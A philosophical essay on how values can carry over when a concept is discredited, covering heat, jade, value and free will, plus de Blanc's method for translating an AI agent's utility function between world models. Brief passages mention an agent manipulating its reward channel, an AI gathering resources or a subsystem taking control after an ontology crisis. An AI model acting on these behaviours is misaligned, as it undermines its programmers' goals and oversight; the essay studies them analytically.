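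Putnam expected that any rule requiring natural referents would only add one more statement to our theory, which we could again make true by changing what its words refer to. Lewis answered that the referents have to *be* natural, and that it isn't enough for our statement about naturalness to come out true.

A preference for natural kinds would help a great deal in judging successors. For example, we could define a property that a body has if people have already examined it and its molecules are moving, or if nobody has examined it and it carries an electric charge. In every case anyone has checked, this property goes with felt warmth and melting ice just as molecular motion does, yet nobody would propose it as the successor of heat. Lewis's criterion explains why. It also keeps a rescuer who never admits a mistake from putting together whatever collection of things matches his old beliefs.

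Applying the criterion requires a way to measure naturalness. According to *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (Williams 2011), Lewis counted only the properties of fundamental physics as perfectly natural, and any other property as less natural the longer its shortest definition in terms of those properties. This measure might break the tie that Field found in Newton's use of "mass", since the word would refer to rest mass if that is more natural than relativistic mass.

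*Eligibility and Inscrutability* (Williams 2005), an earlier paper by the same philosopher, argues that the criterion can select the wrong referent. It starts from a theorem of logic that every consistent theory has a *model*, an assignment of things to its words that makes all its statements true. For example, a theory might consist of just two statements, that there is a dog and that there is something that isn't a dog. Both are true if the theory is interpreted as being about only the numbers 0 and 1, with "dog" applying only to 0, even though neither number is a dog.

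Williams then takes everything a community considers obvious, and assumes that it is consistent and could be true in a world with finitely many things. We can make it true of numbers in the same way. Since there are finitely many numbers on the list, we can specify what each word applies to by listing them. The specification would be enormous, but it would have a definite length, m.

The ordinary interpretation, on which "dog" applies to dogs, also has a length, because we have to define dogs in terms of fundamental physics. Its length depends on how far down physics goes. In a world just like ours from quarks upwards, but where quarks are made of smaller particles, the definition of a dog is longer because it has to include the structure of a quark. Each further layer of particles makes the definition longer. With enough layers, the ordinary interpretation becomes longer than m, while the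 numerical one stays the same length.

Both interpretations make everything the community believes true. By Lewis's standard, the numerical one is now more natural, so people in that world who call their dogs are referring to numbers. They behave exactly as we do and differ from us only in the structure of particles they may never detect. Williams finds this incredible, and adds that we have no reason to be confident that our own world isn't like theirs. Lewis introduced naturalness to make reference determinate, but in such a world it would make words refer to the wrong things.

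The objection is strong against using naturalness to fix the reference of a whole language at once, but much weaker when we want a successor for a single concept and the other words already have their meanings. For example, numbers aren't candidates for heat, because they don't melt ice. Williams also points out that the argument depends on Lewis's view that perfectly natural properties are found only in fundamental physics. If some properties in chemistry or biology are also perfectly natural, extra layers beneath the quarks needn't lengthen the definitions, but we then have to accept more basic properties.

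A more ordinary version of the problem remains for somebody with a value to protect. A bather in a hot bath probably enjoys something closer to the rate at which energy enters his skin than to the average energy of the water molecules. That rate depends on his circulation and the thickness of his skin, so defining it in terms of physics would take far longer. Lewis's criterion therefore favours the average energy of the molecules. But the bather had no reason to care which quantity has the shorter definition, and a kind that matters to physicists can easily matter less to him.

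Williams considers measuring the naturalness of candidates by the length of their definitions in English instead, and shows that this would give odd results. If the French word "vert" covered slightly bluer shades than "green", the rule would wrongly imply that French speakers were referring to green, because English has a short word for it. English also seems an arbitrary foundation for reference in general. A person could less arbitrarily rank candidates by what is simple in terms of her own concerns, but she would no longer be relying on a distinction in nature.

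Successors are also hard to judge when several concepts have to be replaced together. Williams describes three rival interpretations of three words. Each interpretation is the most natural for a different word, but A beats B on two words, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. We can't tell from these rankings alone which interpretation is best overall. We would need to know *how much* more natural each one is. Someone looking for successors to free choice, guilt and desert could end up with rankings like these.

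### Strictly and loosely speaking

Lewis applied the idea of an imperfect realizer to value. In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1989) proposed that a thing is a value exactly when we would tend to value it in ideal conditions. He took valuing something to be, roughly, wanting to want it, so a smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes she didn't does not value smoking. The ideal conditions are those in which we imagine the thing as fully and vividly as we can.

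This candidate satisfies much of what people believe about values. It connects values with motivation, and it allows people to be mistaken about them, because someone may not have imagined a thing well enough to know whether she would value it. But it makes values depend on human psychology. According to the summary of the 1999 reprint, the theory doesn't quite imply that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, "but it comes too close for comfort". Many people think cruelty would be bad even if everyone were disposed to enjoy it, and that we would have reason to care about values whatever we were like.

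Lewis thought nothing could meet that last condition. He therefore gave two verdicts. "Strictly speaking", Mackie was right and there are no values, because a genuine value would have to do something impossible. "Loosely speaking", there are values, because the name can go to something that deserves it imperfectly. Lewis saw no further fact that would make either verdict the correct one. He thought it was largely a matter of temperament whether to announce that there are no values or to say calmly that values are not quite what some people supposed, and he preferred the calm response.

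The two verdicts correspond to different pass marks. There are no values if a candidate has to score 1, but there are if a somewhat lower score is enough. This also clarifies the disagreement over how to read Mackie. If Berker's interpretation is right, Mackie gave objectivity too little weight for its absence to rule out moral values.

Michael Smith reached a similar conclusion from a different theory in the same symposium. Smith (1989) held that an act is right if one would want to do it after reasoning correctly from principles such as that it is desirable to relieve someone's pain when one can. If no such principles are valid, he wrote, judgements that an act is right are all, "strictly speaking, false". But he denied that this would force us into an error theory, because we could conclude that "rightness isn't everything we thought it was". Smith and Lewis disagreed about how likely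 it was that no such principles are valid. Smith saw no obstacle in principle to saying that reason requires moral concern, whereas Lewis thought that calling the requirement "rational" would only relabel the problem.

Even the loose verdict might not be available. Lewis's definition refers to what "we" would value under ideal conditions, but people might still value different things under those conditions. Egan (2012) explains in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* that such a theory could then become an error theory, because nothing would produce the right response in everyone. The candidate, already imperfect, would then lack another feature people expect of values.

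Lewis is calm about whether anything deserves the word "value", but his calm is harder to share in the case of the woman who kept a promise at great sacrifice because she thought she had to, whatever she wanted. She can accept both that there are no values strictly speaking and that there are values loosely speaking, since the two verdicts use different standards. But she still has to decide whether to keep her next promise, and being told that there are values loosely speaking doesn't tell her whether a loose value is worth the sacrifice.

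David Chalmers drew a related distinction in *Perception and the Fall from Eden* (2006), a paper about colour. He imagines an Eden in which an apple is red just as it looks, with a simple quality spread over its surface. Science gives us no reason to think that real apples have that quality. Chalmers suggests that an experience of a red apple has two conditions of success. It is *perfectly* satisfied only if the apple has the simple quality, which never happens outside Eden. It is *imperfectly* satisfied if the apple has whatever property plays enough of that quality's role in our world, such as normally causing experiences of red. Even in the second case, the simple quality is the standard by which we judge what can stand in for it.

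For Chalmers, both conditions belong to the same experience, so we needn't choose between them. Similarly, the warmth-lover could say that if he thought of warmth as a simple quality, moving molecules satisfy his wish for a warm world imperfectly, and only Eden would have satisfied it perfectly. This seems more accurate than either the claim that he has nothing he wanted or Yudkowsky's claim that he has exactly what he wanted. He still has to decide whether imperfect satisfaction is good enough. People who have accepted the physics of colour mostly go on enjoying sunsets, which suggests that it often is. But a believer who wanted God's forgiveness might get no comfort from the nearest thing to it.

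### Letting the agent set the weights

The weights considered so far measure how important each belief is to the meaning of a word. A person deciding what to care about could instead use weights that measure how important each feature was to *her*. Suppose the warmth-lover puts 0.9 on felt warmth and divides the remaining 0.1 among the other beliefs. Molecular motion then scores at least 0.9, even if all of that 0.1 goes to (d). An admirer of Lavoisier who prized heat as the subtlest of fluids might put 0.6 on (d), and molecular motion would then fail for him. Even if the two agree about the physics and the meaning of "heat", only the warmth-lover's value survives, which seems right because they wanted different things.

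These weights are also easier to discover than the linguistic ones. Before anyone knew the truth about heat, we could have asked both men to choose between a stove that warmed the room without any fluid and a jar of the fluid that nobody could feel. We would not have needed a theory of reference to learn from their answers what each man valued.

Whether it is circular to use someone's values to decide what they should value depends on what that person is trying to do. In a footnote, Williams warns against using people's attitudes to measure the simplicity of a theory of meaning. The philosophers he discusses want to explain how thoughts and words come to be about anything, so they can't take for granted attitudes that are already about something. The warmth-lover isn't trying to explain this and only wants to know how his existing likes and dislikes apply to a world of molecules.

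The charge is more serious when the discredited concept is value itself. If a woman has learned that nothing is valuable in the way she thought, she may wonder whether she is entitled to use her values to weigh anything. Lewis's account gives her a partial answer, because wanting to want something is a psychological state that doesn't disappear when she stops believing that objective values support it. She can still use it to set the weights, but she can't use it to show that she *ought* to trust it, so the method won't help her if she needs that assurance first.

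A worse kind of circle arises when someone chooses the weights to get the result she wants. The citizen learns that every choice has earlier causes, notices that she still wants wrongdoers to suffer, and concludes that independence from earlier causes can't have mattered much to her. She sets the weights to fit her wish and then uses them to justify it, so she would reach the same conclusion whatever she had learned.

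Her past judgements can provide a check. Suppose she once excused a violent man after doctors found a tumour in his brain, saying that the tumour had made him do it. This suggests that earlier causes mattered a lot to her when she had nothing to protect. She might answer that the tumour mattered because it had destroyed his ability to understand what he was doing, and that an ordinary upbringing doesn't do this. If so, she should be able to point to cases in which she treated causes that destroy understanding differently from causes that don't. She may, for example, have judged a man whose tumour made him furious but left his understanding intact. If she excused him too, her new weights don't describe what she valued before.

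The citizen can decide how closely a successor must match free choice without relying on the wish to punish. If the warmth-lover accepts a poor successor, at worst he becomes fond of something that doesn't deserve it, but if the citizen does, somebody may spend years in prison for no good reason. Her concern for people who might suffer needlessly gives her a reason to demand a very close match, even before she has decided whether anyone deserves to suffer.

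## Computing a translation between two models of the world

In Lewis's method of closest fit, somebody has to choose the weights. De Blanc wanted a computer to find each state's nearest counterpart using only the two models. He was thinking of artificial agents with utility functions written by their programmers.

Such an agent would avoid an ontological crisis if it cared only about its own sensory input, because it keeps the same sensors when it changes its model. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI works this way, trying to maximise a reward that it receives through one input channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because programmers care about what the agent does to the outside world. The reward is only a proxy for that, and the agent may try to manipulate it. The woman who wants her friends to actually be happy would object for the same reason.

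### Two models and a map

De Blanc considers only *finite-state models*. Such a model has a limited number of hidden states, which the agent can't observe directly. At each step the agent acts, and the world enters a state that depends on the action and on the previous state. The agent then sees something that depends only on the new state. Chance can play a part in both, so two kinds of table describe the model:

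- Tˣ, one table for each action x, gives the probability that the action leads from any given state to any other.
- A gives the probability of each observation in each state.

A subscript 0 marks the old model's tables, and a subscript 1 marks the new model's.

The *translation map*, φ, takes a state of the new model and returns probabilities over the states of the old one. It runs from new to old because the utility function U accepts only old states. If φ gives old state i the probability φ(i|s) when the new state is s, the translated utility is

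V(s) = Σᵢ φ(i|s) U(i)

or U∘φ for short. The map does the job that g did for temperature, except that g gave a single temperature and φ can spread its answer over several states.

De Blanc wants φ to depend on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models have the same structure, φ should match their states one to one, and if their structures are nearly the same, φ should come close to such a match. He expects the models to be similar because both describe the same reality. That seems optimistic, since Stahl's theory of burning also described reality, but it had a substance leaving the burning material when in fact one combines with it.

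To find φ, he adds a second map from old states to new ones, which he calls φ⁻¹, although it need not exactly undo φ. The agent can then predict the result of an action either directly in the new model, or by translating its state into the old model, predicting the result there and translating that back. A good pair of maps makes the two predictions agree, whichever model the agent starts from. The agent should also expect the same observations in corresponding states of the two models.

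The predictions will rarely agree perfectly, so de Blanc measures the mismatch by *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If outcome i has probability pᵢ in one distribution and qᵢ in another, the divergence in bits is

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ)

This is zero when the distributions are identical. If p makes an outcome certain and q gives it a probability of a half, the divergence is 1 bit. It is 2 bits if q gives the outcome a quarter, and infinite if q rules it out. Here p is the prediction that a model makes directly, and q is the prediction by way of the other model. To compare two tables, he adds up the divergences for all their starting states. The program then looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that make this total as small as possible:

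Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The products read from right to left, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ means translating into the old model, taking action x there and translating back. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each observation term, and the tables then have the wrong dimensions to be multiplied. The version here follows the paper's description in words.)

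This total doesn't include the utility function U. The program matches the two models by what the agent's actions will lead to and what the agent will see, without using any information about what anybody wanted.

### A corridor with an extra place

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to go past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Then it discovers the corridor has five places.

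The program started with random maps and kept making small changes that reduced the total, a technique called hill-climbing. This can get stuck at a map that no small change improves even though a very different map would be better, and different runs did end at different maps. The best map from ten runs was:

| Place in the new model | Translation into the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
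| 2 | 2 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The middle place has no exact counterpart, because it is two steps from both ends, whereas each inner place in the old corridor is one step from one end and two from the other. The map therefore splits the middle place almost evenly between the two inner places. Even with this map, the total mismatch is about 10 bits.

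The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, which is what de Blanc thinks the agent should intuitively want. The split in the middle doesn't matter here, because the old utility function gave 0 to both places. If the goal had been to stand at the third of the four old places, the translated utility would have been 1 at the new fourth place and about 0.5 in the middle. The agent would then treat standing in the middle like a coin toss between success and failure, even though it would know exactly where it was. The 0.5 measures how much the middle resembles the old goal, and it isn't obvious that a place that half resembles the goal is worth half as much.

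De Blanc also mentions an answer he thinks is less plausible, which is that the agent should perhaps stand one step short of the right end, since the corridor is longer than it expected. This could easily be correct. Suppose the programmer chose the right end because she thought a power socket was there, and she had found the socket by counting three steps from the left end. In the new corridor, three steps from the left end is the fourth place. The program would still send the agent to the fifth, because the agent's sensors detect the right end and neither model includes the socket.

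### Four places that look alike

A smaller example shows that the method can fail even when the models fit perfectly. An agent's first model has four identical-looking places in a ring, numbered 0 to 3. The agent can step clockwise or anticlockwise, and it values standing at place 0. It then adopts a new model that also has four identical-looking places in a ring, with its own numbering.

One perfect translation matches 0 with 0, 1 with 1 and so on. But we could also rotate the ring by k places and let

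φₖ(s) = s + k (mod 4)

Taking a clockwise step and then translating gives the same result as translating and then taking the step, so the transitions match exactly. The observations match because there is only one kind. The total mismatch is therefore zero for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3. But the translated utility assigns 1 to a different place in the new model for each k (place 0 for k = 0, place 3 for k = 1, place 2 for k = 2 and place 1 for k = 3), so any of the four new places can inherit the value.

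Using the numbers to choose would violate de Blanc's requirement that labels be irrelevant. Hill-climbing might well find one of the four maps, but which one would depend on the random numbers it started with. Averaging the four maps would give every place a utility of a quarter and leave the agent indifferent about where it stood. The average is also a very poor translation, because it predicts each step no better than a random guess among four places. This gives an error of 2 bits for every action in every state of both models, or 32 bits altogether.

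We could try to repair the method by also matching the agent's beliefs about where it is. If the agent were sure it was at place 0 in the old model and at place 2 in the new one, only one rotation would fit. But De Blanc's total has no term for these beliefs, and the repair wouldn't help an agent that had lost track of its position.

Real environments are seldom so symmetrical, but people value some differences that affect nothing they could observe. A widower may care which of two identical cups his wife used to drink from. If his model of the kitchen records nothing else that distinguishes the cups, a translation that swaps them predicts the future as well as one that doesn't.

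De Blanc also calls the method ad hoc, and says that it applies only to certain models and isn't practical for large ones. The number of states grows so fast that a system of 300 switches has more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, and φ needs a column of probabilities for each state. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and actions. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, or models whose time steps differ in length. These limits would all matter for the warmth-lover, whose new model contains an enormous number of molecules moving continuously. The paper also doesn't explain why Kullback–Leibler divergence is the right measure, and a different measure might select a different map for the same two models.

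### When a translation goes wrong

Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *AI ontology crises*, a post on LessWrong, asked how bad a failed translation could be for an AI system. In his example, an agent wants to maximise pleasure over time and then learns relativity, in which the time between two events depends on who measures it. If it counts time by its own clock, it might accelerate happy people to nearly the speed of light, because their pleasure would then last longer by that clock. If it counts by the clocks people carry, it might forbid them to move, because less time passes on a moving clock. Armstrong distinguished five kinds of crisis:

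| What happens | His estimate of the danger |
|---|---|
| The AI can no longer make sense of the world | None, and very unlikely to happen |
| Its values become unrecognisable, and nothing it does affects them | Low |
| Its values become unrecognisable, but it can act on them | Very high |
| It has its old values with a lot of noise added | Maximal |
| It has its old values with a little noise added | High |

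A smaller error isn't necessarily less dangerous. Armstrong thought people might notice if an AI had bizarre values, but would find it hard to notice that a nearly correct translation had gone wrong. These are informal judgements about hypothetical systems, but they raise a problem for any method that aims for the smallest mismatch. A small mismatch in predictions can accompany a large change in what the agent does.

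Commenters disputed his view that an AI would probably do nothing if it couldn't affect what it valued. One suggested that it would gather resources in case it could. Another worried that some subsystem, such as the part that manages the AI's memory, would keep acting coherently and end up in control.

A more basic objection was that an agent of this kind would never abandon its ontology. If the programmers give it a *prior*, its initial probabilities for every possibility, and a utility function over the same possibilities, it can change only the probabilities. If the world is unlike any of those possibilities, the agent will either become more and more confused or find one that reproduces what it sees. Its utility function will still apply, but it may no longer correspond to anything the programmers wanted.

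The corridor shows how this could happen. Suppose the agent's prior allows only corridors of four places, in which it sometimes slips and stays where it is. It walks from the left end and reaches the right end after four steps instead of three, so it concludes that it slipped once. If it walks back and forth all day, it will come to believe that it slips once on every crossing, rather than that the corridor has a fifth place.

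The objection is right about such agents, and de Blanc partly anticipated it. He suggested that in practice, before turning on the agent, a programmer might give it a family of models and have a computer translate the utility function into each one. The agent would then never face a crisis, but the programmer would need a good translation for every model. Humans don't seem to start with a complete list of possibilities. Nobody in 1750 had assigned a probability to quantum mechanics, for example, so the objection gives humans no way to avoid the problem.

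### Giving utilities to events

Perhaps the mistake is to define utility over complete states of the world. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski (2020) argues against what he calls *reductive utility*, the view that a possible world is a complete arrangement of whatever is physically basic, such as quarks, and that a utility function gives each world a number that a computer could calculate. If someone values beauty, calculating her utility must therefore involve identifying beauty from a description of quarks.

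Demski prefers a framework due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which an agent assigns probabilities and utilities to *events*, the things it can think about. "The bath is warm" is an event, and so is "this quark is moving left". Neither is more basic than the other, and the framework need not include any completely detailed worlds. The agent has to keep its numbers consistent. If A and B can't both happen, then

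V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

where P is probability and V is utility. In other words, the value of an event is the average value of the ways it could happen, weighted by how probable they are.

One advantage is that the agent doesn't have to evaluate an entire future. Demski describes someone who gets 10 for pressing a button on any day she likes, but −10 if she never presses it. No calculation that covers only finitely many days can confirm that she never presses it. But she can estimate how likely she is to press it, and lower the estimate each day she doesn't press it.

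This proposal suits the warmth-lover in one respect. His preference for a warm bath is already about an event he understands, so he can act on it without first restating it in terms of molecules. That makes him similar to Wei Dai's humans, who keep their everyday model and consult physics when they need it.

But the framework doesn't settle what happens to the preference when he learns the physics. Suppose he values a warm bath at 10 and thinks it equally likely that heat is a basic quality and that it is only motion. He might value the bath at 10 in either case, or at 20 if heat is basic and 0 if it is only motion. Both valuations average 10, so both are consistent. When he learns that heat is only motion, the bath's value stays at 10 under the first valuation and falls to 0 under the second. Demski's framework therefore allows both rescue and despair, as the older one did.

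A review published with the essay makes a related criticism. The reviewer agrees that the problem of changing ontologies is real, but thinks the Jeffrey–Bolker framework offers at most a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent describes events and how its evaluations change as it learns. The reviewer also thinks the problem can be solved without giving up utility functions.

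### Concepts with a guaranteed counterpart

De Blanc's program always produces a best map, even when the best is poor. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask instead when a concept in one model is *certain* to have a counterpart in another. A *latent variable* is something that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a loaded die. Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and two models with latent variables L (old) and M (new). The theorem assumes two things:

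- *Agreement*: both models give the same probabilities to everything that could be observed in X₁ and X₂.
- *Mediation*: each latent variable explains the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. Once we know its value, observing X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.

It then says that L is certain to be a function of M, whatever M the new model uses, if and only if L also satisfies a third condition:

- *Redundancy*: we can work out L from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

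Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a *natural latent*. If L can be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, then L is part of the information they share. M explains everything they share, so anyone who knows M can work out L. Redundancy is also necessary. Suppose the new model uses X₁ as its latent variable, which is allowed because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by observing X₁. L is a function of this M only if we can work it out from X₁ alone. The new model could equally have used X₂, so we must also be able to work out L from X₂ alone.

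The temperature of a gas comes close to satisfying the conditions. When a container of gas has reached equilibrium, any two well-separated portions give almost the same estimate of its temperature. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about the detailed motions in one portion from those in the other. Any later theory that makes the same predictions about the two portions, and explains the connection between them, must contain something from which we can calculate the temperature, at least approximately. The function g is therefore guaranteed to exist for any such theory, so U(g(x)) will be defined.

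The theorem tolerates some error in mediation and redundancy. In a worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with a second batch of 1,000 flips. Both batches usually give the same answer, but they may differ if the coin is nearly fair. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, knowing all the flips in one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's answer. The theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the answer.

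A scientist can check these conditions before anyone has thought of the new theory, which she can't do with de Blanc's method. However, natural latents don't always exist, and the agreement condition fails for the corridor. An agent that starts at the left end and steps right three times should see the right end under the old model but not under the new one. Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only about the two parts of the world in question, so an old theory can be wrong elsewhere, but someone would still need to find two parts that it got right.

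Here the two models share a set of predictions, and values again play no part. The theorem helps someone only if the thing she values is a natural latent. In the ring, no observation reveals which place the agent is at, so the valued place fails the redundancy condition and the theorem correctly offers no guarantee. A friend's happiness is a harder case. Her face and voice may both show that she *seems* happy, but an illusion could produce both, so neither establishes that she is. The theorem might therefore guarantee a counterpart for seeming happy but not for being happy. Similarly, no witness can observe that a choice was independent of earlier causes. A concept that fails the conditions could still have a counterpart in a particular new theory, so the failure doesn't show that the concept should be given up.

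### Matching the features that someone values

One recent approach does include the value in what it matches. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study how to learn what a person wants from her ratings of an AI system's behaviour, when she may misunderstand what the system did. They describe her ontology as a list of features that matter to her. Each possible course of events ξ has a certain amount λᵢ(ξ) of feature i, and she gives that feature a weight Rᵢ. The value of ξ to her is

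G(ξ) = Σᵢ λᵢ(ξ)Rᵢ

In one example, a child cares about four features of a story. She rates four stories −3, 1, 0 and 4. Since we know how much of each feature she thinks each story has, we can solve four equations to find the weight she gives each feature: −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons.

A *linear ontology translation* expresses each of her features as a weighted sum of the features another model uses to describe the same events, and it must be correct for every possible course of events. Lang and Forré also require it to translate the new model's account of her beliefs into what she actually believes. They prove that, if such a translation exists, the new model can represent every set of values she could have over her features, along with the ratings she would give. Her values can't disappear in the translation, because the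 features being translated are the things she values.

Because the translation must be a weighted sum of the new model's features, the result depends on which quantities the model lists as features. Suppose someone values the total kinetic energy of a gas, and the new features are the number of molecules and their mean kinetic energy. The total is the product of the two, which no weighted sum of them can give in general. If we add total kinetic energy to the list, the translation becomes trivial, even though we have learned nothing new about the gas.

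Lang and Forré also show when symmetry is harmless. They imagine a robot hand and a button on a grid of four squares, and a person who wants the hand to press the button but doesn't care how the scene is oriented. If we know that orientation doesn't matter to her, we can work out exactly what she wants from her ratings, even though she sees the grid from only one side. Without that knowledge, some ambiguity remains. Likewise, the four rotations of the ring would all give the same utilities if the agent valued its four places equally. The choice of rotation matters only because the agent values one place above others that its model treats as identical.

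The method requires knowing which features a person values, and Lang and Forré admit that nobody has an explicit list of these for humans. They suggest using the internal features of large AI models, hoping that human concepts are weighted sums of them, but they haven't tested this.

Even with a complete list, ratings can fail to determine what a person values. In another of their examples, a programmer rates code and never notices that one piece contains a security flaw. Her ratings are then consistent with her liking such flaws, and they rule this out only when she rates code in which she does notice one. The warmth-lover's old preferences are incomplete in the same way, since none of them concerned a world in which heat is only motion.

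## Concepts with several successors or none

Gaps in someone's old preferences do the most harm when a discovery leaves no single obvious successor to a concept. In terms of Lewis's scores, several candidates might pass, the best might fall short, or all might score close to zero. If several pass, the person still has what she wanted and must decide how to go on wanting it. If the best falls short, she has to ask whether a poor successor is better than none. If all score close to zero, there is no successor, and she has to decide what to do with the words and habits that grew up around the old concept.

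### Two kinds of jade

Chinese carvers had prized jade for thousands of years before the French mineralogist Alexis Damour showed in 1863 that it was two minerals, nephrite and jadeite. Nephrite, the stone of the ancient carvings, is a silicate of calcium, magnesium and iron. Jadeite, which reached China from Burma in quantity only in the eighteenth century, is a silicate of sodium and aluminium. Both are tough, take a high polish and can be green, so each fits most of what a collector believed about jade.

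A collector who learns that "jade" refers to two different minerals could value both, value only one, or work out why she valued jade and use that reason to decide.

She can value both jadeite and nephrite in more than one way. Suppose a first piece of jade was worth 10 to her and a second would have added only 5, because she already had some. She owns a piece of nephrite, and a dealer offers her a piece of jadeite. If she still treats jade as one kind of thing, the pair is worth 15. If she values the two minerals separately, each piece is the first of its kind and the pair is worth 20. Her old preferences are compatible with both answers, because she had always assumed that all jade was made of the same stuff.

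She could instead keep only nephrite because the ancient carvers used it. But that is a good reason only if they were part of why she cared about jade, so she is already asking why she valued it.

Yudkowsky's example of chili peppers and fireplaces raises the same problem. On Arbital, he says that someone who valued both as "warm" might conclude, in line with his default, that there are two physical kinds of valuable warm things. But he also allows that she might change her mind about one of them, and he admits that it is then less obvious what should inherit the value.

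Asking why a person valued warmth helps decide which successors to keep. In 1997 physiologists in David Julius's laboratory reported that capsaicin, the chemical that makes peppers hot, acts on a nerve receptor that also responds to temperatures above about 43 °C. The burn of a pepper and the burn of a fire therefore reach the brain partly by the same route, so a man who valued warmth for how it feels has a reason to keep both. But peppers don't heat a room, so a man who wanted the world around him to be warm has a reason to keep only the fire.

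This method can fail, though. The collector may have had several reasons that she never needed to separate. Nephrite is tougher and connects her with the oldest carvings, while jadeite is slightly harder and comes in the most brilliant greens. If she loved jade as the brilliant green stone of the ancient carvers, neither mineral is quite what she loved, and asking why she loved it only replaces a choice between minerals with a choice between reasons. Or she may have had no deeper reason. Similarly, if a man simply likes warm things, no deeper reason will tell him whether a pepper counts as warm.

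At that point they have to decide, because there is nothing left to find out. They can decide lightly, since nobody is harmed if a collector counts both stones as jade. People who have used a concept to justify harming others have to decide more carefully, and free will is the best example.

### Ultimate responsibility

Some scientists think experiments on the brain have already discredited free will. In a 1983 study, Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked people to make a small movement whenever they liked and to report when they first intended to make it. The reported intention preceded the movement by about 200 milliseconds, but electrical activity in the brain had begun to build up at least 350 milliseconds before that.

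Pereboom and Caruso, in *Hard-Incompatibilist Existentialism*, don't believe in free will either, but they reject this argument. The electrical activity may have been an urge that came before the decision. The participants had also consciously decided to move at some point when they heard the instructions. And nearly everyone who believes in free will accepts that the causes of a free choice go back to events the chooser was unaware of. Pereboom and Caruso think the case against free will rests on philosophical arguments instead.

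Galen Strawson offers a particularly short one. Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, calls it the Basic Argument, and one version runs roughly as follows:

1. People act as they do because of how they are.
2. So nobody is truly responsible for an action without being truly responsible for some of the mental traits that led to it.
3. Nobody can be truly responsible for those traits.

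It follows that nobody is truly responsible for anything they do. To support the last premise, Strawson imagines somebody trying to meet the requirement. She would have to choose her own character based on preferences she already had. To be responsible for that choice, she would have to have chosen those preferences too, based on still earlier ones, and so on without end. Chance wouldn't solve the problem, because if a random event in her brain made her kinder, she would be no more responsible for that than for her genes.

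The argument therefore works whether or not every event has a cause. No physicist could have found that people create themselves, as one might have found that heat was a fluid. If Strawson is right, the citizen who wants wrongdoers to suffer for their free choices had reason to question that desire without any scientific findings.

Strawson means the kind of responsibility that would make it at least intelligible that God could justly send some people to eternal torment and others to eternal bliss. He thinks atheists can have this idea too, and that it comes from ordinary experiences of choice. Suppose, for example, you are on your way to buy a cake with your last ten pounds when you meet someone collecting for Oxfam. What you do next seems completely up to you, and Strawson says it will go on seeming so even if you accept his argument.

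The premise that people must be responsible for their traits is the most open to challenge. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that common sense partly supports this requirement and partly contradicts it. We may pity a violent man when we hear about his childhood, yet we also blame cruel people for their cruelty without asking what caused it. Daniel Dennett has compared regress arguments like Strawson's to a proof that there are no mammals, on the grounds that every mammal has a mammal for a mother and the series can't go back forever. The proof fails because mammals emerged gradually from animals that weren't mammals, and perhaps responsible adults emerge similarly from children who aren't responsible.

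That reply works well for everyday responsibility, but less well for the kind that could justify hell. A gradual process that nobody chose might well produce an adult who understands what she is doing, but it is much harder to see how it could make her the ultimate source of her character. Strawson himself notes that people ordinarily have a strong tendency to hold someone responsible simply because she is aware of facing a choice, whatever formed her character. So even if his argument succeeds, part of what people have meant by responsibility is real. He concludes that no punishment is ultimately just, although he grants that punishment may be indispensable in practice.

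### Pereboom against basic desert

Derk Pereboom argues that nobody deserves blame or praise in the sense of *basic desert*. A wrongdoer would deserve blame in this sense just because he did wrong and understood that it was wrong, whether or not blaming him does any good.

Pereboom argues first against *compatibilists*, who think that people can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. His best-known example has four versions, in each of which a man called Plum murders a woman called White for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists manipulate Plum's brain just before he deliberates, so that he reasons selfishly. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, his community trained him to reason selfishly when he was too young to resist. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything.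 Plum meets the compatibilists' conditions in all four versions, because he understands what he is doing, acts on his own desires and isn't compelled.

Most people would excuse Plum when neuroscientists manipulate him. Pereboom sees no difference between successive stories that could make Plum deserve blame in the last one. In *Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism*, he states the core idea generally, that ordinary causes beyond a person's control threaten basic desert as much as manipulators do.

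An obvious reply is that Plum is a victim of other people only in some of the stories. Pereboom answers that we would excuse him just as readily if a machine that had formed by accident did the same things to his brain. A compatibilist can go through the stories in the opposite order, starting from her certainty that an ordinary murderer deserves blame and concluding that Plum deserves it even when the neuroscientists are manipulating him. Neither order is more logical than the other. But anyone who would excuse Plum in the first story needs to find a difference between that story and an ordinary murder, and that includes the citizen if she really excused the man with the brain tumour because the tumour had made him do it.

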